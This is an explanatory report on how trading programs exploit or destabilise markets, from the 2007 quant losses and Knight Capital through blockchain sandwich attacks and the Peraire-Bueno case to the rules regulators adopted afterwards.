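The losses of August 2007 happened over days instead of minutes, with little effect on the market as a whole. Many hedge funds used computer models to buy shares that seemed cheap and sell short others that seemed expensive. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. Between August 7 and 9, several of these funds suffered some of the worst losses in their history.

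Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind because they didn't have the funds' records. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on three consecutive days, a combined loss of about 12 times its usual daily variation, then made 5.92% on the Friday. With the eight-to-one borrowing they thought typical of such funds by then, the gains and losses would have been four times as large. A fund that lost 27% in three days might well have had to sell before the rebound.

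Khandani and Lo suggest that in August 2007 one or more large funds sold off a portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet a margin call elsewhere. The sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares those funds had shorted. The similar funds lost money and cut their own positions, which caused further losses for the rest. Forced sales spread the same way in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. In later work with detailed trading data, Khandani and Lo inferred that market makers also began withdrawing capital on August 8.

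In August 2007, a fund that recognised that others were about to sell could have sold the same shares first and bought them back on Thursday evening, but no one has shown that any fund did. Khandani and Lo inferred the selling from prices, and in their simulation, sales made to exploit other funds would have looked the same as sales made for fear of further losses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

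On August 1, 2012, an old program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest US market makers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a program Knight had stopped using years before, so when the market opened, the missed server started running the old program.

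That program was meant to split a customer's order into small ones and stop when the customer had enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, so the program could not detect that an order had been filled and kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders into the market and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares held and $3.15 billion in shares sold short, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the companies, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

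Much of this loss must have become other traders' gain. A program that buys repeatedly without regard to price is a very easy target for order anticipators, and firms had 45 minutes to notice it. But market makers would also have earned a good deal by quoting as usual and selling to any buyer. The SEC's order dealt with Knight's failure to control its own systems, and it doesn't establish whether any firm recognised the pattern and bought ahead of it. Even if one did, the original cause was an installation error.

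### The Treasury market on October 15, 2014

Treasury bonds trade in one of the most liquid markets in the world. On the morning of October 15, 2014, after weak figures on retail sales, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 16 basis points and rose back again between 9:33 and 9:45, with no further news. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a spike in prices.)

Five US agencies published a joint staff report the next year, based on records that identified the firms trading. High-speed firms did most of the trading in those minutes and accounted for the largest part of the imbalance between buying and selling. They kept supplying most of the quotes, but in smaller amounts. The banks that traditionally made markets in Treasuries widened their spreads and at times nearly stopped offering bonds for sale. The staff found no single cause.

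Kirilenko and colleagues cite this episode as a reason to think that the Flash Crash wasn't a one-off. The episode is poor evidence of exploitation, because a fast firm that buys during a price spike may be trading ahead of slower buyers, setting off their programs, or closing a bet that the price would fall, and the published figures don't show which.

### February 5, 2018, and trades that anybody could calculate

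A few popular funds and notes let investors bet on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move. Some offered the opposite of each day's change in the price of VIX futures, and others offered double it. Both kinds had to trade near the end of every day to deliver those returns.

Suppose an inverse fund has $1 billion of assets and is short $1 billion of futures. If the futures rise by 10%, the fund loses $100 million, leaving it with $900 million of assets and a short position worth $1.1 billion. It must buy $200 million of futures to make the two equal again. A fund that doubles the change starts with $1 billion of assets and $2 billion of futures. After the same rise it has $1.2 billion of assets and $2.2 billion of futures, but needs $2.4 billion of futures, so it must also buy $200 million. In general, a fund of either kind with assets *A* must buy 2 × *A* × *x*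 of futures after a rise of *x*.

On February 5, the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%, and VIX futures rose sharply before the funds had to trade. The March *Quarterly Review* of the Bank for International Settlements reported that about 116,000 VIX futures, roughly a quarter of the market, changed hands in one minute, at 4:08 p.m. The funds' purchases raised the price, which increased the amount they had to buy. The VIX more than doubled over the day, from about 17 to 37. The largest inverse note, XIV, lost 96% of its value, and its issuer, Credit Suisse, closed it down.

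Traders could work out the funds' purchases from public figures, as they could for the oil fund's monthly rolls. But buying VIX futures ahead of the funds raised the price, which increased the amount the funds had to buy, whereas the oil fund's sales stayed the same size whatever the price. Each extra 1% rise in the price forced a $1 billion fund to buy another $20 million of futures. Trading ahead of the funds could therefore have amplified this crash much more than it hurt the oil fund.

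Whether Credit Suisse manipulated the market is unproven. Investors in XIV sued the bank, alleging that it had issued more notes while knowing that its own hedging trades would wreck their value when volatility jumped. In 2021 the federal appeals court in New York let their manipulation claim go ahead, but the judges had to decide only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to manipulation. Credit Suisse could also argue that it had to hedge because the amount it owed investors depended on the price of VIX futures.

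### Citigroup's mistaken sale

On May 2, 2022, a typing error by a Citigroup trader in London started a crash that regulators later examined. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and some European share indices had briefly dropped.

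In May 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's London trading arm £61.6 million after a trading mistake. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and the bank's monitoring staff had been slow to react. The regulators blamed the bank's controls and accused nobody of exploiting the mistake.

### Forced trades, similar programs and missing quotes

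In most of these episodes, someone traded without regard to price. The fund in 2010 followed a volume target, the VIX funds followed a formula, and Knight's and Citigroup's programs followed mistaken instructions. In 2007, lenders or risk limits probably forced the first sales. There is good evidence from other markets, including price patterns around changes to the S&P 500 and the oil fund's rolls, that traders anticipate such orders. In the crashes, this is only suspected, most strongly in February 2018, when the funds' trades were public and self-reinforcing.

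Two programs that both sell when the price falls can push each other into losses without either having a model of the other. The 2007 funds had chosen many of the same shares, and in 2010 the firms buying from Waddell & Reed used similar algorithms that reacted in the same way at the same time, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. This similarity is a good explanation of why prices fell so far, but it isn't exploitation unless one firm counted on the others' reaction.

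Market makers cut back or withdrew in 2007, 2010 and 2014. Sniping, in which faster firms trade against stale quotes, may have contributed indirectly, because a market maker that expects it has more reason to withdraw when prices are moving quickly. There is good evidence of sniping in the 2010 data, but it is a guess that sniping drove market makers out. The firms that spoke to CFTC and SEC staff gave other reasons, such as doubtful data and their own risk limits.

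Smaller crashes, which happen often enough to be counted, give somewhat stronger evidence against fast firms. *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs* describes a study by Bellia and co-authors of 65 flash crashes in 37 large French shares during 2013. High-frequency traders set off about 70% of them, sold more as prices fell, and kept selling aggressively instead of helping the price recover. This is evidence that they amplified crashes and sometimes caused them, but it doesn't prove exploitation, since a firm can start a crash by hurriedly selling its own shares. Researchers would also need evidence that the firm expected other programs to follow, such as a record of repeatedly selling first and buying back at the bottom.

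## Bots that reorder blockchain transactions, and the bots that rob them

It is hard to prove that one program exploited another during a stock market crash, but exchanges that run on a blockchain leave better evidence. A blockchain, such as Ethereum, is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks.

A trader on Ethereum can send a transaction to the public mempool, where it waits for a place in a block. There, anyone can see what the trader wants to buy, how much they will spend and the worst price they will accept. Arrival time doesn't fix the order of transactions within a block, so a bot can pay to have its own transaction placed directly before or after the trader's. The ledger permanently records every completed trade, with the accounts and amounts. Aquilina and colleagues needed a regulator's legal powers to get comparable detail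 about trading in London.

The ledger doesn't identify account owners or show how a transaction reached its block. To tell whether a trade was visible beforehand, researchers rely on separate logs of the mempool, which have gaps.

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.

### How a sandwich attack works

On many blockchain exchanges, people trade with a pool of two assets instead of through an order book. A program sets the price so that the product of the two reserves stays constant. Suppose a pool charges no fee and holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 2,000,000 USDC (a coin that tracks the dollar). One ETH costs about 2,000 USDC. Someone who spends 20,000 USDC receives 9.90 ETH, which keeps the product at 2 billion.

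In a sandwich attack, a bot sees this purchase waiting, buys first, lets the victim buy at a higher price, and then sells.

| Trade | USDC in the pool afterward | ETH in the pool afterward | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | 24.39 ETH |
| Victim spends 20,000 USDC | 2,070,000 | 966.18 | 9.43 ETH |
| Bot sells 24.39 ETH | 2,019,032 | 990.57 | 50,968 USDC |

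The bot makes 968 USDC. The victim gets 0.47 ETH less than without the attack, worth about the same. If the bot had bought and sold with no trade in between, it would have got back exactly 50,000 USDC, so all of its profit comes from the victim. Traders call the bot's purchase front running, although the bot's operator owes the victim no duty.

The bot also takes much less risk than order anticipators in stock markets, who have to guess whether a large buyer will keep buying. It can read the size of the victim's order. When the victim's transaction is public, the bot can usually submit all three trades as a bundle that executes in sequence or not at all.

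Without fees or a price limit, the bot always earns more by making its first purchase bigger. A bot that spent 2,000,000 USDC on that purchase would take about 15,000 of the victim's 20,000 USDC. Traders therefore set a limit, which cancels the trade if they would receive too little. With a 1% limit, the victim must get at least 99% of the ETH they would have received without the attack. The bot earns the most by pushing the price just far enough to reach that limit.

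| Pool's fee on each trade | Victim's limit | Bot spends first (USDC) | Bot's profit (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50,000 | 968 |
| 0.3% | None | 50,000 | 669 |
| None | 1% | 10,126 | 202 |
| 0.3% | 1% | 10,141 | 140 |

The bot must also pay for its place in the block, and competing bots can bid that price up until little of the 140 USDC remains. With a 0.3% fee, a purchase of less than about 6,000 USDC isn't worth attacking in this pool. Tightening the price limit further would protect the victim more, but ordinary price changes would then cancel more of their trades. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also models the bot's profit as depending on the size of the victim's trade, the depth of the pool and the price limit.

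*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a real attack that followed the same pattern. On May 10, 2025, a trader spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO. A bot bought RATO before the trade for about 1.59 ETH and sold right after it for 1.64 ETH. The trader received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, and the bot gained about $128 before costs.

### Counting the attacks

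*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) gave the subject much of its vocabulary. It described bots that outbid one another for earlier places in a block, and called these contests "priority gas auctions", after Ethereum's term for the computing work that users pay for. It used "miner extractable value" for the profit available to miners, the computers that then chose the order of transactions. It also warned that this profit could destabilise the blockchain. If the trades in an old block were worth more than the reward for making a new one, a miner might earn more by rewriting the old block.

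The most complete recent count comes from Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*. They searched trades from July 2023 to June 2026 for sandwiches, in which an account buys and then resells the same amount with somebody else's purchase in between. To avoid counting ordinary two-way trading, they kept only bots that had made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them profitable, and that made at least a quarter of all their trades as part of sandwiches.

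| | Sandwiches | Bots | Share profitable before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, victims visible in the mempool | 1,786,785 | 195 | 98.9% |
| Ethereum, victims who used private routes | 30,607 | 7 | 91.9% |
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | 88.0% |

On Solana, a faster rival to Ethereum, bots made $383 million from sandwich attacks and kept $345 million after fees, or about $12 an attack. On Ethereum, one bot carried out more than half of the attacks on visible trades.

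These totals depend on what share of a bot's trading the researchers required to be sandwich trades. Sandwich trades made up only 29% of the largest Ethereum bot's trading, so if Heimbach and colleagues had required a third instead of a quarter, they would have excluded that bot and counted about 760,000 attacks on visible trades. On Solana, requiring half would have reduced the count from 28 million to 18 million. Looser methods can badly overcount. Gogol and colleagues studied rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately, record the results on Ethereum, and keep pending transactions private. Most of the sandwiches that simple methods flagged there were false positives, and the median flagged sandwich lost money after costs.

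### Private routes and auctions

Ethereum's developers organised the trade in transaction order rather than trying to abolish it. They did this mainly through MEV-Boost, a program that about 90% of validators used by 2024, according to CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024). Validators, which have replaced miners, are the computers that take turns to propose blocks. Under MEV-Boost, the owners of bots send their bundles to specialist firms called builders, which assemble whole blocks and bid to have them chosen. An intermediary called a relay shows the validator only the header, a summary of the best block. The relay reveals the transactions after the validator signs the header, which commits the validator to publishing the block unchanged. This spreads the profits among validators and stops them from copying the bots' trades,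 but it doesn't protect people whose trades are sandwiched.

Users can protect themselves by sending transactions privately to builders. The share of Ethereum trades that appeared in the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% three years later, and the number of public sandwiches dropped sharply. Heimbach and colleagues found fewer than 2% of Ethereum's sandwiches on private routes, so these routes have probably prevented many attacks. Their count of private sandwiches is conservative because it covers only bots that specialised in private victims.

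Some private services also run auctions in which bots bid to trade immediately after a user, and the user gets part of the winning bid. The services reject bids for sandwiches, but bidders need some information about the trade to bid. About 63% of the victims on private routes appeared in the records of at least one such auction. One service, MEVBlocker, hid real transactions among decoys, while another, MEV-Share, published scrambled transaction identifiers with selected details. A bot that subscribed to both could scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers and match them against MEV-Share's to identify the real transactions and fill in missing details. A third service, Blink, relied on vetting its bidders and showed them everything. Heimbach and colleagues can't prove that the attackers got their information this way, but they found that all seven bots probably belonged to one owner.

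Private transactions can also become public by accident. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrives too late, after its contents have gone out to the network. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 private transactions that bots sandwiched after a discarded block exposed them. They couldn't tell whether anyone had caused a block to be discarded on purpose. Doing so would come close to what Daian and colleagues feared.

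On Solana, bots found another way to see pending transactions each time somebody closed one off. Solana has no public mempool and forwards each transaction to the few validators due to produce the next blocks. Until March 2024, a company called Jito let bots watch transactions on their way to many of those validators. After Jito shut this service down, the Solana Foundation and two large investment pools withdrew their backing from validators that appeared to help sandwich bots. Validators with unusually many attacks went from hosting 50% of all attacks to 2%. Attacks averaged 28,000 a day after Jito's shutdown, rose to 46,000, and settled at about 20,000.

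The bots had usually placed their trades directly on either side of the victim's, but from October 2025, 96% of attacks spanned more than one block. Victims were now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up more than 37% of victims, at least 13 times the app's share of trades. Axiom marked nearly all of their transactions with a flag that forbids front running, but the flag applies only to bundles sent through Jito, and most of the attacks showed no sign of using such bundles. The apps may have leaked information, or their users may have traded tokens with small pools, which are easier to attack.

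Hiding transactions doesn't help a trader whose next order is easy to guess. On Base, a rollup, three wallets spent similar amounts of ETH on a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot bought each token a block or two before the wallets did. It was right about half the time and made only $206 before fees, but it apparently never needed to see a pending transaction. A fund whose program buys 200 shares every minute is predictable in the same way.

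### Tokens built as bait

A sandwich bot buys almost anything that somebody else is about to buy, which makes it easy to exploit. A token is a program, and its creator can write one that anybody can buy but only the creator can sell at full value. The creator sets up a pool of the token and some ETH, then posts a large purchase as bait. A bot buys first but can't resell the tokens at full value, so its ETH stays in the pool, which the creator can empty. A witness at a 2025 trial testified about Salmonella, a well-known bait token, according to Inner City Press (2025).

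Bots can defend themselves by simulating a trade before they make it. In June 2026, an attacker got around such checks and took about $7.5 million from Jaredfromsubway, the best-known sandwich bot. As Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* explains, the attacker created fake tokens and let the bot make small, real profits on them over 97 blocks. During these trades, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to spend its ETH and dollar coins, and never withdrew it. The attacker then used that permission to take everything at once. Simulating any one of the early trades would have shown a profit, and the bot did not account for the permissions the trades left behind.

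### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from three sandwich bots by using ordinary tokens and rearranging the bots' transactions.

The brothers set up 16 validators and waited until one was due to propose a block. They put eight bait purchases into the public mempool, and the bots responded with their usual bundles. The relay sent the brothers' validator the header of a block that contained those bundles. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) reports that the validator signed the header with two important fields set to zero, so that the network would reject the block. The relay revealed the transactions without checking those fields.

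The brothers now had the bots' signed purchases and could publish a different block. They kept the purchases but replaced the bait with their own sales of the same tokens to the pool.

An invented example shows why the bots lost so much. A pool that charges no fee holds 10 ETH and 1,000 tokens, and somebody offers to spend 5 ETH on tokens with no price limit. A bot that spends 90 ETH first receives 900 tokens and expects to sell them for about 94.95 ETH after the victim buys, taking nearly all of the victim's 5 ETH. If the person behind the offer instead sells 900 tokens after the bot buys, they collect the bot's entire 90 ETH, and the bot's own 900 tokens would then fetch less than 5 ETH. Bots commit a lot of money for a small gain because they assume that nobody can separate the three trades (the bot's purchase, the victim's purchase and the bot's sale), and the brothers had found a way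 to do so. The network fined their validator about 1 ETH for signing two blocks at once.

In May 2024, prosecutors in New York charged the brothers with four counts of wire fraud (obtaining property by deception over electronic communications) and related conspiracies. They dropped one count a year later. At the trial in October 2025, prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch", while the defence compared it to stealing a base in baseball, according to Blockworks. The jury deliberated for three days without agreeing, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

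Both sides then argued over whether the evidence could support a conviction. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, submitted a brief saying the government was using the prosecution to impose new rules retroactively. On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers, so they won't face a second trial.

She ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved that the brothers made any material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, she reasoned that the bait trades weren't a promise to be sandwiched, because nobody who puts a trade in the mempool agrees to that. She also found that the malformed signature was false, but that the relay never checked the false fields, so they didn't affect what it did. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

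Her point about the signature is open to question. A relay that checked the fields would have refused to release the transactions, and under her reasoning a relay that didn't check them can't have been deceived. That would make it almost impossible to complete a fraud on a program by sending it bad data. Prosecutors had argued that the signature as a whole tricked the relay, because the relay releases a block's contents only to a validator that has committed to publishing them. A human clerk who accepted a forged document without reading it closely would probably still count as deceived. But Clarke could reasonably ask prosecutors to identify a false statement that somebody had relied on, and the bots' owners never dealt with the brothers.

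The ruling doesn't decide whether the scheme was market manipulation, which prosecutors hadn't charged. *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* makes this distinction between fraud and manipulation about an earlier case. In that case, another judge rejected wire fraud charges over trades on the crypto platform Mango Markets because the platform had no rules to misrepresent. US commodities law also forbids manipulative devices, and prosecutors may be able to prove that someone used one without proving a false statement.

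### Whether it is wrong to rob a sandwich bot

Many people in the industry sympathised with the brothers. The bots lost their money only because they were trying to take money from strangers. The defence called the bots "predatory", and Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* opposed holding validators to a standard of honesty that the software doesn't enforce. On that view, the only binding rules on Ethereum are those in its code.

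These arguments don't fit together well. If anything the code allows is acceptable, then so is sandwiching, and the bots' owners did nothing to deserve their loss. If sandwiching is wrong even though the code allows it, the brothers can't use the code as an excuse either. Their defenders would need to say that taking from a wrongdoer is permissible whatever the code allows, and most people would accept that more readily if the money went back to the wrongdoer's victims. But the brothers kept it, as a researcher known as Banteg pointed out in CoinDesk's *What the DOJ’s First MEV Lawsuit Means for Ethereum* (2024).

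Prosecutors also said that tampering with MEV-Boost threatened everyone who relied on it, including users who had never sandwiched anyone. They cited the brothers' shell companies and online searches for "how to wash crypto" as signs that the brothers knew they had done wrong. That evidence is less clear because a witness testified that the money left through Coinbase, a large regulated exchange, partly to pay taxes, and that the owners of the sandwich bots had been pursuing the brothers.

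There is little good evidence that such attacks protect ordinary traders by making sandwiching riskier, though that would be a better defence of them. Heimbach and colleagues counted 1.8 million public sandwiches on Ethereum, all of which took place after the brothers' exploit. Some bots have probably become more careful about what they buy, which would help people trading obscure tokens, but nobody seems to have measured this.

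After losing $7.5 million, the operator of the Jaredfromsubway bot sent the attacker a message beginning "Well played". The operator asked for about half of the money back within 48 hours and threatened to involve the police. Some of the bot's own victims also wrote to ask the attacker to repay their losses.

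## Rules and safeguards, and whether they worked

Exchanges and courts were already dealing with manipulation and runaway programs before 2010, but the Flash Crash pushed regulators to do much more. Some of the resulting rules ban certain conduct, some require checks on trading programs or put duties on the firms that run them, and some stop trading for everyone when prices move too fast. Only the bans are aimed mainly at exploitation, while the rest were mostly meant to prevent crashes and errors.

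### Finding out who placed the orders

To enforce a ban on spoofing, investigators must show that the same trader placed both the large order and the small one, but in 2010 no US agency had one set of records covering every exchange. CFTC and SEC staff took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of that year's flash crash. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options, with a code for the customer behind each. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. In 2025, after complaints about privacy, the SEC let them stop sending individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. Investigators can still use the code to link one person's orders, but must ask the broker who the person is.

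The UK's FCA announced in August 2026 that from April 2028 it would cut the fields in firms' transaction reports from 65 to 52, saving firms about £108 million a year. It calls these reports the "backbone" of its market oversight, but they cover completed trades, so a spoofer's cancelled orders don't appear in them.

### Checks on the program

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. Traders called this naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of the risk. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

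The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 ended naked access. A broker must now run every order through automatic checks before it reaches an exchange. The checks must block any order that would exceed a credit or capital limit or that looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker has to control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

Brokers had to comply with the SEC's market access rule from July 2011. Thirteen months later, an old program at Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. A limit on Knight's total position, checked before each order went out, would have stopped the program early. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds similar faults. Its publication *Market Access Rule* lists brokers that set limits too high for their business,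 couldn't show how they had chosen them, or relied on several separate controls without considering them together.

The EU's rules cover more stages of a program's use. They come from MiFID II, a 2014 law, and a set of technical standards. One of these standards, RTS 6, covers firms that use trading algorithms. Its formal title is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017). It requires a firm to test a program away from the live market and have a designated person approve its release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the program's positions, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on how many exchanges it uses. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

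While the program is running, price collars block orders priced too far from the market, and other limits cap the size of each order and the number of messages. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a staff member turns it back on. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders, and it must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order.

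The standard's time limits make it better at catching a malfunction like Knight's than fast manipulation. Staff must get an alert within five seconds of signs of disorderly trading, which would have been soon enough to save Knight most of its loss. But Coscia's software completed a series of spoofing trades in about two-thirds of a second, and the last phase of IMC's attack on ABN AMRO's stop-loss order took no more than a second. For manipulation, the standard separately requires surveillance software that can produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, which may be soon enough to punish a manipulator but is too late to protect the first victims.

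### How well firms apply the checks

Citigroup's London trading arm was subject to Britain's version of these rules when its trader made his mistake in May 2022. The crash hit Nordic shares especially hard. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators then reviewed the checks firms apply before sending orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such checks but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

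Much of ESMA's advice fits what went wrong at Citigroup. ESMA distinguishes a soft block, which a trader can dismiss, from a hard block, which a trader can't override without a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. The pop-up that the Citigroup trader dismissed was a soft block. ESMA also wants firms to apply their limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces an execution algorithm cuts it into. A firm that checked only the pieces could approve a $189 billion sale a few million dollars at a time. The briefing isn't binding (ESMA, 2026).

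British firms have a mixed record too. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined firms that trade with their own money. According to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*, the review covered ten firms, whose self-assessments had improved since an earlier review in 2018. The FCA still found material weaknesses in testing, compliance oversight and surveillance for market abuse. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) later disclosed that the regulator had asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal promises to fix specific problems. These reviews are good evidence about compliance, but they can't show how many errors or manipulations the checks prevented.

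ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses artificial intelligence. Firms must retest a program after a material change, and ESMA's briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component as a change that should prompt a retest. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The European rules on responsibility are clearer than the Ontario standard under which Oasis escaped part of its liability. Under them, a firm that rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying, whatever its supplier did.

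### Duties on the firm

The CFTC, the US futures regulator, tried to go further and then retreated. It asked for ideas in September 2013 and proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in 2015. The proposal would have required many firms trading directly on futures exchanges to register. Traders, the firms that clear their trades and the exchanges would each have needed risk controls. Firms would also have had to keep their programs' source code and show it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena.

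Trading firms objected strongly to the last part, since the code is often their most valuable secret. A 2016 revision limited registration to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, and required the commission itself to approve requests for code. The firms still opposed it. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and adopted three broad principles instead. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

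The principles are easier to adapt to new technology than a detailed rule, but they leave each exchange to decide what is adequate, and exchanges earn fees from the firms they are supposed to restrain. Losing access to source code probably matters less than it seemed to at the time, because investigators would learn little from a neural network's code without its training data and trading records.

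Since October 2024, China's securities regulator has required investors to report their accounts, funding and strategies before they trade by program. The exchanges' detailed rules, in force since July 2025, class an account as high-frequency if it sends or cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. The exchanges can charge these accounts more, and they monitor all program traders for abnormal behaviour, including placing orders very quickly and making large trades in a short time.

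The authorities had already shown how they would use such a standard. On February 19, 2024, the fund manager Lingjun sold about 2.6 billion yuan ($360 million) of shares in the first minute of trading. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred it from trading for three days. They only had to show that it had sold too much too fast, not that it had misled anyone. This standard is easy to apply, but it also punishes funds that sell quickly for honest reasons and gives officials a lot of discretion when prices are falling.

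Germany's high-frequency trading act of 2013 combined several of these duties. It required firms to get a licence and label orders that came from algorithms, and it required exchanges to charge for excessive use of their systems and limit the number of orders per trade. Because these rules arrived together, it would be hard to attribute any later change in German trading to one of them.

### Charging for messages

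A limit on the ratio of orders to trades is meant to discourage firms from sending large numbers of orders they will cancel. If the limit is 100, a firm that makes 400 trades in a day can send 40,000 orders without a charge. If it sends 50,000, it pays a charge on the extra 10,000.

The order-to-trade ratio is a poor test for spoofing. Coscia's small orders traded about 36% of the time. If his software had placed three large orders for every small one, he would have sent about 11 orders per trade, far below most limits. Sarao's layering program would have exceeded a limit on the day of the Flash Crash, when it changed its orders many thousands of times and hardly any of them traded. But an honest market maker that updates its quotes in hundreds of thinly traded shares might exceed a limit too.

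Studies of such charges found that they reduced messages, though often with drawbacks. In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began to bill brokers partly by the number of messages they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, used records that distinguish individual traders and found that messages fell by 30% and the average spread rose by 9%. Individual investors earned less on their waiting orders, while institutions did better on orders that traded at once. Korajczyk and Murphy studied the same charge and also found wider spreads and lower costs for institutions.

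These results make sense if the same fast firms were making markets for small orders and trading ahead of large ones. The charge would have discouraged both, helping institutions at the expense of people who trade a few hundred shares. Institutions may also have adapted to the change faster.

The Italian exchange introduced a charge on high order-to-trade ratios in the same month. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity*, found fewer shares waiting in the order book and wider spreads after the charge than before it. From September 2012, the Oslo exchange charged firms that sent more than 70 orders for each one that traded, but didn't count orders that stayed in the book for more than a second. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots*, found that traders' ratios fell while spreads and the number of shares on offer hardly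 changed. They credit the exemptions, which spared traders who left their quotes up long enough for others to use. The different results suggest that the design of a charge matters more than its size, although Norway is a small market and 2012 was an unusually turbulent year for Italian shares.

### Price bands and halts

A circuit breaker halts or limits trading when the price moves too far too fast. Since 2013, every listed US share has had a price band, which the exchanges call limit up-limit down. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, the band runs from $38 to $42. If any of the shares offered at $38 are still for sale after 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and resumes with an auction.

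Under this rule, Accenture's shares couldn't have fallen from about $40 to one cent within three minutes, as they did in the Flash Crash. The rule applies whether an error, a forced sale or a spoofer causes the fall. The SEC also banned stub quotes in late 2010, so market makers now have to quote within a set distance of the market price.

The bands were tested most severely on August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. Exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Because some securities were halted and others weren't, arbitrageurs couldn't be sure of trading both a fund and the shares it held, and some funds traded far below the value of those shares. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a pause. The bands had prevented trades at absurd prices, but they had also broken connections between markets, and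 some economists consider a similar breakdown one of the causes of the 2010 crash.

Halts could also cause the falls they are meant to stop, through what economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund plans to sell 10,000 shares during the afternoon, the market is down 4.5%, and trading will stop at 5%. The fund may sell at once for fear of being stuck, and if others do the same, the fall reaches 5% sooner.

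In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. The index triggered both halts on the first trading day. On January 7 it hit the 7% limit only a couple of minutes after trading resumed from the first halt, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry before trading stopped for the day.

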